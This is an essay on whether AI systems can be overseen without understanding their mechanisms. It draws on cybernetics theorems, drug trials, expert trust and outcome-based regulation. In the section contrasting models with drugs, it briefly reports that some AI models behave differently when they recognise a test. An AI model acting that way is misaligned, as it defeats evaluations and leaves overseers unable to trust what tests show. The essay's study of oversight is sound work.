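A model can easily seem impossible to understand just because nobody has examined it, and Henry (2026) describes such a case in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. Investigators of a recent AI incident worked mainly from what the models had written, and as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the internal activity of the main model involved. Henry acknowledges that this was not simply a choice, since DeepMind's researchers had said that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complicated environments.

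In Cammarata's figures, however, the estimated share of readable neurons rose from under 2 per cent in 2023 to around 90 per cent in 2026. The models, tools and definitions all changed in that time, so the figures do not measure progress on one scale. They do show that it would have been unwise to treat the 2023 figure as a fact about neural networks in general. Ball's essay rests partly on a suggestion by Chris Olah, a founder of the field, that rare features might form a kind of unobservable dark matter. Olah offered this as a possibility "barring significant breakthroughs", so it is as much a forecast about methods as a claim about networks.

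The premise is well supported as a claim about the present. People cannot now follow the mechanisms of the most capable systems well enough to explain most of what those systems do. It is still a conjecture that human minds could never do so, because nobody has yet given an adequate argument from the first claim to the second. Irreducibility, where it holds, prevents only some predictions. The argument from size rules out a short account of everything a model does, but an overseer would not need one if she could get dependable answers to her questions.

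Whether the obstacle is permanent or temporary may not matter much to an overseer who has to make a decision this year. Amodei described interpretability as being in a race with model capability, and an explanation that takes years to produce is of little use if the company has replaced the model by then. The difference matters more for the kind of oversight she builds, because a permanent obstacle would mean that oversight by outcomes and limits has to be good enough to rely on indefinitely. If the obstacle is temporary, such oversight could be provisional, and she would have good reason to make developers keep the weights and records that later tools could read.

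## Whether controlling a system requires a model of it

The third premise of the argument for understanding is that an overseer must know a system's mechanism to predict what an intervention will do. The closest thing to a proof of this comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things that began in the 1940s. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, published in 1970, presents the claim in its title as a theorem. If that claim is true in the ordinary sense of "model", nobody can regulate well a system that nobody can model, and the most capable systems may be among these.

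### Counting disturbances and responses

One of the two, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, had already proved a simpler result, the law of requisite variety. For example, suppose a thermostat reads the weather through an outdoor sensor and controls the heater in a village hall. Without heating, the hall would be at 8, 12, 16 or 20°C, depending on which of four kinds of night it is. The heater has four settings, which add 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. The table gives the temperature that results from each combination.

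| Unheated hall | Off (+0) | Low (+4) | Medium (+8) | High (+12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 8° | 12° | 16° | 20° |
| 12° | 12° | 16° | 20° | 24° |
| 16° | 16° | 20° | 24° | 28° |
| 20° | 20° | 24° | 28° | 32° |

Suppose the heater's two upper settings are broken. The steadiest plan, reading down the rows, is then low, off, low, off, which gives 12, 12, 20 and 20 degrees. No plan can produce fewer than two different temperatures. No temperature occurs twice in a column, so two kinds of night can end at the same temperature only if the heater is on a different setting for each. The number of kinds of night that can end at the same temperature is therefore at most the number of working settings. With all four settings working, the hall can be at 20 degrees every night.

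In general, if no outcome occurs twice in a column, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Here V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. In base 2, four kinds of night have a variety of 2 bits and two settings have 1 bit. The outcomes therefore have a variety of at least 1 bit, which means at least two temperatures.

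The surroundings sometimes absorb part of the disturbance without any response. Suppose better insulation leaves the unheated hall at 16 degrees on the two colder kinds of night and at 20 on the two milder ones. Two settings are then enough to hold it at 20. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, accounts for this buffering by subtracting a further term, K. In the insulated hall K is 1 bit, so the calculation becomes 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

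Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law of requisite variety is a limited tautology, not a general law. Ashby had already accepted that it did not depend on experiment, since it describes which arrangements of a table are possible. It can still be useful, as arithmetic is, but only where a real situation fits such a table. It also has little to do with mechanism. A caretaker could fill in the whole table by trying each heating setting on each kind of night, without knowing how heat gets through a wall.

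### The good regulator theorem

The later theorem appears to require more. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider three variables: the state of the system, S; the regulator's response, R; and the outcome, Z, which S and R together determine. In the hall, S is the kind of night, R is the heater setting and Z is the indoor temperature. Each state has a fixed probability. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state.

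Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter:

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂ (1/p(z))

The entropy of the hall's temperature is zero if the temperature is always the same, and 1 bit if it is equally likely to be either of two values.

The theorem, which has a short proof, is that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in one fixed way, so that R = h(S) for some mapping h.

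1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome *a* and sometimes one that leads to outcome *b*.
2. Moving probability from the less likely of two outcomes to the more likely one always lowers the entropy. If the two are equally likely, moving it either way does so.
3. The regulator could make such a move by always giving one of the two responses in that state, so it was not optimal.
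4. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all the responses used in a given state lead to the same outcome. Keeping one and dropping the others leaves the outcomes as they were and makes the regulator simpler.

Suppose all four kinds of night are equally likely in the hall with the broken heater, and the thermostat follows the best plan except on 12-degree nights, when it switches at random between off and low. The hall is then at 12 degrees with probability 3/8, at 16 with probability 1/8 and at 20 with probability 1/2, so the entropy of its temperature is about 1.41 bits. If the heater always stays off on 12-degree nights, the entropy falls to 1 bit, the lowest that two settings allow.

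The "model" in the paper's title is the mapping h. For the hall, it consists of four entries: low, off, low, off. It contains nothing about heat loss or boilers, and doesn't distinguish an 8-degree night from a 16-degree one. Conant and Ashby knew they were choosing a definition. They observed that "model" and related mathematical terms have so many senses that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting them, but thought this case worth singling out. Even so, they concluded that making models, once optional, was now compulsory, and that the brain must model its environment.

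### What critics made of it

Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) concludes that the theorem is neat mathematics about entropy but reveals little about models. In some set-ups, the best regulator satisfies the theorem even though it gives the same response whatever the state of the system. Low entropy also doesn't make an outcome desirable. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as a good regulator because the temperature hardly varies.

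John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps "the most misleading" ever attached to a mathematical paper. He objects that a regulator which copied its input to its output would count as a model of a very complex system, and that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. That assumption leaves out much of the difficulty of overseeing an opaque system, whose state the overseer cannot fully see.

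An ordinary household thermostat has no outdoor sensor and responds only to the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior, since the temperature has to go wrong before the thermostat can correct it. They compare it with a cow's defences against cold. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but the cow relies mostly on nerves in its skin, so when icy air blows past, its temperature rises without falling first.

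Much like a household thermostat, an overseer who judges by results can respond only to errors that have already occurred. A regulator who fines a bank when defaults exceed a limit, for example, has to let some defaults happen. Ashby thought such regulation very valuable where errors vary in size, because small errors then give the information needed to prevent large ones. It offers no protection against a disaster that smaller errors don't precede.

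People still disagree about whether a thermostat has a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper that argues against machine consciousness, accepts the 1970 theorem and grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature. A commenter on Harwood's second post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), says that a thermostat models nothing, yet keeps a room at the temperature the user has set.

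Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain how both could be right. They call a system a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25°C. It turns the heating on below 20 and off above 24, and the room never drifts more than a degree past either point. The room is therefore between 19 and 24 degrees whenever the heating is on, and between 20 and 25 whenever it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's "beliefs" about the room. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently with what the regulator does and senses, as a careful reasoner's would.

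The theorem implies that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it can be interpreted as having only one belief, that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator must begin with building a model.

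### When a regulator does need a model

Wentworth also looked for conditions under which a regulator must hold a model in a more serious sense. For example, a caretaker might read the weather forecast in the afternoon and write a note, then receive a booking later and have to set the heater using only the note and the booking. If every booking is for the same kind of event, the note need only contain a heater setting. But if the booking could be for a dance, a flower show or a delivery of frozen food, the note must say more about the weather.

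Wentworth proves that the note must amount to a full probability distribution over the states of the system, given the forecast, under four conditions:

- The regulator has to make the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator must store some of it.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can set enough different tasks. For any two forecasts that imply different probabilities, at least one task must call for different action.

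This is a real necessity result, and it partly supports the argument for understanding. The "state" in the theorem could include facts about an AI system's internals. An overseer who may face many kinds of decision about that system, most of them unforeseen, needs to retain much more information about it than one who enforces a single limit. But the caretaker's note records only how likely each state is, not how any state comes about. The first condition is also demanding, since an overseer can often do her job adequately without making the best possible decision every time.

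The weaker versions of the theorem prove even less. Harwood extended the original to a regulator that sees only part of the system's state, such as five digits of a ten-digit string. A good regulator then responds the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the hidden state. Harwood stresses that this result, like the original, concerns only how the regulator's outputs relate to its inputs. Almost any internal structure could produce that relationship.

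Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, from the mid-1970s. Suppose a heater warms a hall by 3 degrees for every degree the hall is below 20. On a night when the unheated hall would be at 12, the temperature settles at 18, where a shortfall of 2 degrees produces 6 degrees of heating. It can't settle at 20, because the heater would then add no heat.

Engineers solve this with an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of the shortfall and adds heat in proportion to that total. The total stops changing only when the hall reaches 20, and by then the heat it adds is enough to make up the missing 8 degrees by itself. This steady total is the controller's internal model of the steady cold outside. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the internal model as a copy, inside the controller, of the dynamics of the outside signal. To cancel a disturbance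 that rises and falls once a day, the controller would need a component that can oscillate at the same rate.

Wonham (2018), one of the originators of the internal model principle, states it as two assertions. If a controller works from the error and regulates perfectly, it contains an internal model. If a controller keeps regulating perfectly when the details of the system change slightly, it must both work from the error and contain such a model.

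The model in this principle is of the disturbance, not of the system under control. Wonham's *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) specifies a model of the "outside world" to which the regulator responds. The integrator in the hall has no model of the boiler or the walls, yet it would still bring the hall to 20 degrees if the insulation deteriorated somewhat, provided the heater was powerful enough. But if an electrician crossed the wires so that a call for heat turned on the air conditioning, the integrator would make the hall colder and colder. The designer therefore needs some causal knowledge, but only that the heater warms the hall, not how it does so.

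### Overseers with less variety than the system

The overseer of a capable AI system usually has far fewer responses than the system has ways to go wrong. Suppose a lender's credit model approves or rejects 1,000 applications a day, and the regulator can leave the model alone, issue a warning, impose a fine or suspend it. The decisions can form 2 to the power of 1,000 different patterns, a variety of 1,000 bits. If each pattern needed its own correction, the regulator's four responses could remove at most 2 bits and would leave at least 998, however well the regulator chose among them.

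An overseer can accept coarser outcomes. If she cares only whether the gap in approvals between two groups is within a limit, a vast number of approval patterns count as the same result, and a few responses may be enough. This is why five coefficients were enough for the regulator in Blattner and colleagues' simulation. But an overseer who does this no longer controls which applicants the model wrongly refuses.

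She can also shrink the range of disturbances, for example by limiting the system's permissions. Sometimes the range is smaller than it looks. If hundreds of odd refusals all come from credit files that a bureau merged by mistake, one instruction can deal with them all. Ashby thought that when a regulator's capacity is fixed, finding such regularities may be the only hope. Knowing the mechanism is a good way to find them, but an overseer might also notice them by comparing the refusals.

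Her other option is to add responses, by hiring inspectors or running automated monitors that react to individual decisions. Ashby argued that even a dictator can regulate only as much as one person can, so most of the control in a large system has to come from others. An overseer who delegates to monitors then has to check them, although their reports may be much easier to judge than the system's decisions.

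A 2025 forum post, *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, applies the theory to tests of AI systems. It treats a test as a regulator that should produce "pass" when a system has some property and "fail" when it does not. It suggests that tests for complicated properties such as honesty will have to include a partial model of the system being tested. A commenter could not see how the theorem was relevant, and recommended measuring simple things and validating them extensively. The commenter seems right about the original theorem, because it assumes that the regulator can already see the system's state, while someone testing for honesty is trying to discover that state.

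These theorems support only the weaker reading of the premise that correction requires knowing the mechanism. An overseer needs enough different responses, some information about the situation, and knowledge of which response suits it. She can have all of this while knowing only what effects her interventions have. But the theorems do not refute the stronger reading, because they take the relation between responses and outcomes as given and do not address how an overseer learns it. The caretaker could learn it by trying every setting on every kind of night, since a mistake would mean only one chilly evening. When a trial could do serious harm, or the situation is new, an overseer has to predict the result without trying it, and she may need to know how the system works to do that.

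## Medicines and human experts: governing without a known mechanism

Medicine also learns by trying things out, even though the stakes are high. Regulators let doctors prescribe drugs that pass a trial even if nobody knows how they work. People who want to govern AI by its results often cite this precedent. They also cite human experts, since nobody can follow what happens in a judge's or a surgeon's brain either.

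### What a trial establishes

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed people with mania, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for that purpose in 1970. Doctors still prescribe it for bipolar disorder, although researchers have several theories about how it steadies mood and haven't settled on one.

Suppose 400 people with bipolar disorder join a trial. Researchers pick 200 of them at random to take lithium and give the other 200 a dummy pill, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who has which. After a year, 60 people in the lithium group have relapsed, compared with 100 in the other group.

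If doctors had decided who got lithium, they might have given it to the patients with the mildest illness, who would have done better anyway. With a random draw, the milder cases could end up mostly on lithium only by chance. If lithium did nothing, the same 160 people would have relapsed whichever pill they took, and the draw would have put about 80 of them in each group. A split at least as uneven as 60 and 100 would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 draws. Lithium therefore almost certainly prevented relapses, about one for every five people who took it.

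The trial shows that lithium prevents relapses without showing how it acts on the brain. A doctor can still use the result to predict what prescribing lithium will do, which satisfies the weaker reading of the premise that correction requires knowing the mechanism. A bank could learn about its credit model in the same way, by approving a few hundred randomly chosen applicants whom the model had rejected and counting how many repay.

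But a trial measures an effect on a group. In this one, lithium may have prevented 40 relapses and caused none, or prevented 50 and caused 10, and the totals would be the same. The totals also don't show how lithium will affect children, or people who take it with a new drug. A doctor who knew the mechanism could make an educated guess about these patients, but might otherwise need another trial.

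### The rules around the drug

Regulators and doctors don't rely on clinical trials alone. Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones, so patients have regular blood tests. Doctors often aim for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre of blood, and signs of poisoning commonly appear above 1.5. Regulators also approve a drug only for particular uses. American doctors may prescribe it for others, but its manufacturer may not promote it for them.

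After approval, doctors and manufacturers report suspected harms, and the regulator can add a warning or withdraw the drug. This surveillance finds harms that trials are too small to reveal. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 200 people has about a 2 per cent chance of including a case. Among a million users, there would be about 100 cases.

These safeguards rely on some knowledge of mechanism, although people often say that nobody knows how lithium works. Doctors cannot explain how it affects mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the blood. They can therefore foresee that dehydration, or a painkiller such as ibuprofen, may make a safe dose dangerous. Lithium is a precedent for governing with partial knowledge, including some knowledge of what makes the drug dangerous.

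### London's argument

The philosopher Alex John London applied the lesson of medicine to AI in 2019. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We expect experts to explain their recommendations because some of them can. Structural engineers, for example, know most of the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand.
2. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, and doctors often know that a treatment works long before anyone knows why.
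3. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful tests of results are more reliable than explanations.
4. People should therefore judge a medical AI system by its tested accuracy at a particular task, compared with the alternatives.
5. Anyone who prefers a less accurate system because it is easier to explain is putting patients at risk, unless it brings some other benefit that makes up for the errors.

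Medicine has plenty of evidence for step 3. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to try to prevent it. They developed more cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died.

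*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". It also cites a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields, which suggests that patients may agree with London.

Step 4 is stricter than it looks, because London wants regulators to confine each system to the tasks on which someone has tested it. In a well-known case, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors had sent the asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could safely go home might have killed people. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred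 a more transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the original model was right about the risk of death under usual care, and that the error would be using it for a different decision without testing it for that purpose.

London's reply is correct, but someone has to realise that the two decisions are different. A doctor who could read the model might notice the odd way it handled asthma before any patient was sent home, whereas a trial might reveal it only after some of those patients had died.

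London's restriction suits a program that does one job, such as looking for disease in photographs of the retina. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI agent, because people use such agents for thousands of tasks that nobody has tested separately. Approving an agent only for tested tasks would forbid most of what users want it to do.

### How a model differs from a drug

Aspirin is another drug that doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how it worked. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. The world can also change while a model stays the same, as it did for the credit model in the simulated downturn. Suppose a factory is poisoning people in one postcode, and a model learns that patients from there tend to have serious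 cancers. Five years after the factory closes, the model may still overestimate how dangerous their tumours are.

The resulting harm would be hard to see, because a patient who recovers after surgeons remove a harmless tumour looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. A regulator could therefore demand a new trial after every substantial update, but the company may replace the model before a trial that follows patients for a year is finished.

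Lithium also works the same way whether or not a researcher is watching, whereas some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Are people any more transparent?

The comparison with human judgement avoids some of these difficulties, since people also change their minds and know when someone is watching them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, and afterwards give his income as the reason. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of which witness was telling the truth, although that view may rest on little more than an impression.

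People can sincerely explain decisions they never made. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

Zerilli and colleagues still want AI systems to explain their decisions as people do to each other, by saying what counted for and against them. The input shares and counterfactuals that a lender can give its applicants would qualify. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that an explanation roughly in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided that it tracks the system's behaviour. We predict a chess computer's moves in this way when we assume that it wants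 to win.

However, the reasons people give can influence their later decisions, even when they wrongly explain earlier ones. In follow-up experiments, people who had defended the wrong face tended to choose that face when asked again. A loan officer who says she refused someone because of a low income gives her colleagues a standard to hold her to, and she will probably try to meet it with the next applicant. When a separate program generates explanations for a credit model, those explanations don't constrain the model's later decisions.

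Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for AI. They cite the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A program on the Boeing 737 Max relied on a single faulty sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. Engineers had to examine the program's design to learn how to prevent another crash, because saying that it "believed" the nose was too high wouldn't tell them. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a greater responsibility to inspect and change a program's design than a brain's because doing so is much easier. They add that some networks rely on combinations of pixel values that match no belief anyone could put into words, so everyday explanations may not exist.

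The crash is good evidence for inspecting whatever can be inspected. But an engineer can spot a fault like dependence on one sensor in an ordinary design document, without interpreting a trained network. Where a network is hard to interpret, a duty to make it as transparent as possible may not achieve much.

### Familiar errors and repeated errors

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as AI systems, but argues that the two kinds of opacity differ. Human decision processes evolved slowly and are similar from person to person. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill worries that they may therefore find new ways to discriminate and to hide discrimination, in addition to repeating the prejudices in their data.

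This seems right, and it helps explain why we can govern people without neuroscience. We know that officials favour their relatives and that tired doctors make mistakes, so we have rules on conflicts of interest and limits on working hours. Nobody has comparable experience of a model released last month. Hill concludes that AI needs more transparency than people do, but concedes that the difference might disappear if people had observed one slowly changing kind of AI for a long time. Developers seldom leave a system unchanged for long enough to allow this.

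A single model also repeats its errors wherever people use it. Suppose every doctor misses a certain disease in one out of 20 patients who have it. If two doctors' errors are unrelated, both will miss it in only one patient out of 400, so a second opinion is valuable. If both doctors rely on the same model, which also misses one case in 20, the second opinion adds nothing. Real doctors' errors are partly related, because doctors go to similar medical schools and read the same journals, but their errors are rarely identical.

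Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people, and reply that a supreme court can too. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Their reply answers the point about scale, but not the one about second opinions. However, testers can try a model on 10,000 cases before anyone relies on it, and one correction can repair every copy, neither of which is possible with doctors.

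### Trusting experts and trusting processes

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) thinks that both sides of this debate have chosen the wrong comparison. We don't expect most people to understand a specialist's reasoning. Someone who leaves home because meteorologists forecast a hurricane acts reasonably, even if she would need years of training to understand the reasoning behind the forecast. Ross suggests that we value transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, so opaque AI may be acceptable where people can establish its trustworthiness another way.

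The public cannot follow the reasoning behind a hurricane forecast, but other meteorologists can, and they can say where it goes wrong. If nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, its users have to rely on its record and on whatever checks are in place.

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has tried to say when such reliance is justified. The theory, called computational reliabilism, began as an account of computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), which Durán wrote with Nico Formanek. It holds that someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true or trustworthy outputs most of the time. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to an imaginary program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Doctors can trust its doses if there is good evidence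 of four kinds:

- Developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data.
- Its results reflect the disease and not some quirk of the model.
- The methods used to build it have a history of success.
- Experts have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain the first does not remove the problem, because doctors then need a reason to trust the second. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes a more modest case for trust without full transparency. Any conclusion drawn from evidence may be wrong, even in science done entirely by people, so requiring full transparency from AI before believing its outputs may be asking too much.

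A good score is not enough to show that a process is reliable. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 out of a maximum of 1 on the ranking measure that Alcarva applied to credit models. When the researchers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its performance fell to chance, as expected if the original pattern was really in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in calling a person a criminal from the network's output, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with any serious account of them.

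That verdict is hard to dispute, but it depends on knowing something about the causes of crime, which lie outside the model, rather than on the network's results. So computational reliabilism doesn't support judging a system by its score alone, even though it doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works. It is also unclear how far the theory can do without transparency. Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma say in one place that trust doesn't require transparency, and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

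A program can also be right most of the time and still be too dangerous to use. By this definition, the chemotherapy program is reliable even if it gives one patient in a thousand ten times the proper dose. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, treated many patients without incident, but software faults led it to give others massive overdoses. Durán notes that it had no backup mechanism to stop a software failure from becoming a catastrophe. A fixed upper limit on the dose would protect patients from such an error, whatever its cause.

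Even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors may both trust the algorithm completely and still disagree about the safest response. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### What doctors do with the answer

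The main clinical reply to London, from Hatherley and colleagues, is also based on what doctors do with a prediction. They argue that a less accurate system can be better for patients if doctors understand it and therefore use it well. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts in the relevant field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and users who find it opaque.

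Suppose doctors working alone make the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. An opaque system is right 95 per cent of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases. A readable system is right 90 per cent of the time, and doctors follow it in 90 per cent of cases. If their decision to follow a system is unrelated to whether it is right, they will be correct in 87.5 per cent of cases with the opaque system and 89 per cent with the readable one. They would do better still with the readable system if reading it helped them spot its mistakes.

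With other numbers the opaque system would do better, and Hatherley and colleagues claim only that the readable one may do better in some cases. They argue from studies of how people respond to algorithms, and don't report a trial that compared patients' health under the two kinds of system. Doctors can also trust a program too much. Véliz and colleagues wonder whether transparency would protect against this, but leave open whether opaque systems make it more or less likely.

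The reply is consistent with London's standard of judging by results, but it changes the result to be measured from the program's accuracy to the patients' health. London had also asked for trials that measure such outcomes. Both sides could therefore accept an experiment in which researchers randomly assign the accurate system to some hospitals and the readable one to others, then count how many patients recover.

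## How outcome-based oversight works, and the case for it

A hospital can decide which program to buy by counting the patients who recover. A regulator needs more than these counts, because her rules have to give companies a reason to produce good results year after year.

### Four ways to make a car stop

Suppose a government wants cars to stop safely. It could use any of four instruments:

- A design standard prescribes the means. The government might require a disc brake of a certain size on every wheel.
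- A performance standard prescribes the result and leaves the means open. An American rule, for example, requires a passenger car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour to stop within 70 metres in a standard test.
- Management-based regulation requires the manufacturer to plan for its own problems. It must work out how the brakes might fail, set up checks, keep records, and revise the plan when it finds a new fault.
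- Liability makes the manufacturer pay compensation after someone gets hurt.

Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays even if it took reasonable care, which in effect makes it an insurer (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, *Regulating Algorithms*, 2025). Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, so a court has to judge its conduct as well as the result.

Performance standards and strict liability are forms of outcome-based oversight, while design standards are process-based. Management-based regulation is also process-based, but it governs how a company looks for risks and responds to them. A regulator can enforce management-based regulation without understanding how brakes or AI models work.

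Regulating results is most attractive where a design standard fails to achieve its purpose. A ban on using race in a credit model, like an order to remove postcodes, is a design standard that can fail because other variables may carry the same information. Coglianese and Crum warn in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that such a ban may even stop developers from finding out that their model discriminates. A limit on the gap in approvals between racial groups applies whichever variables the model uses. It also lets the lender switch to a better method without waiting for the regulator's approval.

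### Five decisions

To set up an outcome regime for the credit model, the regulator has to make five decisions:

1. Which result does she want? She may want both few defaults and equal access to credit, and then has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.
2. How will she measure it? "Access" could mean approvals, credit limits or interest rates. To compare ethnic groups she must also know who belongs to which. Blattner and colleagues had to estimate this from people's names and addresses.
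3. What threshold will she set?
4. Who will do the measuring? The bank has the data, but it also has an interest in the answer, as Volkswagen did when it fitted cars with software that recognised emissions tests. She could send government inspectors or independent auditors instead, or, as some have proposed, license private regulators.
5. What happens if the bank misses the threshold?

The threshold is hard to set because results vary by chance. Suppose the limit is a default rate of 5 per cent, and the bank makes 1,000 loans a year. If each borrower independently has a 4 per cent chance of defaulting, the bank will still break the limit about one year in 20. If the chance is 6 per cent, it will stay within the limit about one year in ten. With 10,000 loans, both errors become very rare. In a recession, however, borrowers tend to default together, so even a large number of loans may not show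 whether the bank was careless.

The penalty has to account for undetected breaches. If breaking the limit earns the bank $1 million and the regulator catches one breach in four, obeying is more profitable only if the fine exceeds $4 million.

### Regulating what a system is optimised for

Weinberger wanted public debate about AI to focus on the first of these decisions. He made the case in 2018 in a Wired article, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*, and in a longer version on Medium. According to the news site Quartz, he argued that simplifying a system until people can understand it removes the complexity that makes it useful, and that society should instead decide what to optimise the system for and what it is willing to give up in exchange.

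Weinberger's examples are about self-driving cars, such as whether a car should be optimised for speed or safety, and whether it should save one life if two others would die as a result. People can debate and regulate these choices without knowing how a neural network works, and companies can then optimise the cars accordingly. He expected any such system to make some mistakes, so he wanted regulators to judge its overall performance rather than analyse each error.

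Outcome-based oversight lets the public debate what a system should achieve, which is more practical than debating its billion weights. A town can hold a public meeting, for example, about whether cars should arrive sooner or kill fewer people. The same approach would work for social media, where Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator ask whether a company's system is meant only to maximise viewing time or also to limit people's exposure to offensive content.

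But the objective is only what engineers train the system to improve. A car optimised for safety in simulation may still hit a pedestrian on a dark road, so a regulator who has approved the objective still has to count the deaths. Weinberger's approach also needs many similar cases. Quartz gives the example that if NASA lost a satellite, people would want to know exactly what went wrong. There may be no long record of similar launches to average over, and the engineers have to fix the fault before they build another satellite.

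### Which evidence belongs in the penalty

Economists describe the regulator as a principal, who wants something done, and the bank as an agent, who does it. The principal cannot fully observe the agent's conduct, so she has to base rewards and punishments on evidence about it. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström proved which evidence is worth using.

Let *a* be the agent's conduct, *x* the result, and *y* some further piece of evidence. A contract that already depends on *x* can be improved by making it depend on *y* too, unless *y* adds no information about *a* once the principal knows *x*. In symbols, *y* is useless if the probability of the evidence splits into two factors, only one of which involves the agent's conduct, and that one does not contain *y*:

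p(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)

Suppose a careful bank exceeds its limit on loan defaults in 10 per cent of normal years, and a careless bank does so in 40 per cent. In recession years, the figures are 60 and 80 per cent. A careless bank is therefore four times as likely as a careful one to exceed the limit in a normal year, but only a third more likely in a recession. The fine should depend on whether there was a recession, even though the bank can't cause or prevent one, because a breach is stronger evidence of carelessness in a normal year. Making the fine depend on a coin toss would only add risk, because the toss is unrelated to the bank's conduct. A bank that dislikes risk would respond by lending too cautiously.

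Holmström's result implies that the penalty should depend on what inspecting the model reveals, as well as on its default rate, if inspection shows something about the lender's care that the default rate does not. But the theorem treats this extra evidence as free, whereas inspecting a complex model takes money and skill. The economic case for judging by results alone therefore depends on how much inspection costs and how much information it adds.

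### When paying for results beats inspecting conduct

Gillis and colleagues give an example in which a lender chooses between a risky model, which approves many people, and a cautious one. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Lender's profit, good economy | Lender's profit, bad economy | Public benefit, good economy | Public benefit, bad economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky model | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
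| Cautious model | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In a quarter of cases, the lender's training data contain a warning, and the economy is then certain to be bad. Without a warning, the economy has a two-thirds chance of being good. The regulator wants the lender to use the risky model unless there is a warning. Without regulation, the lender always uses the risky model because it earns more in either economy.

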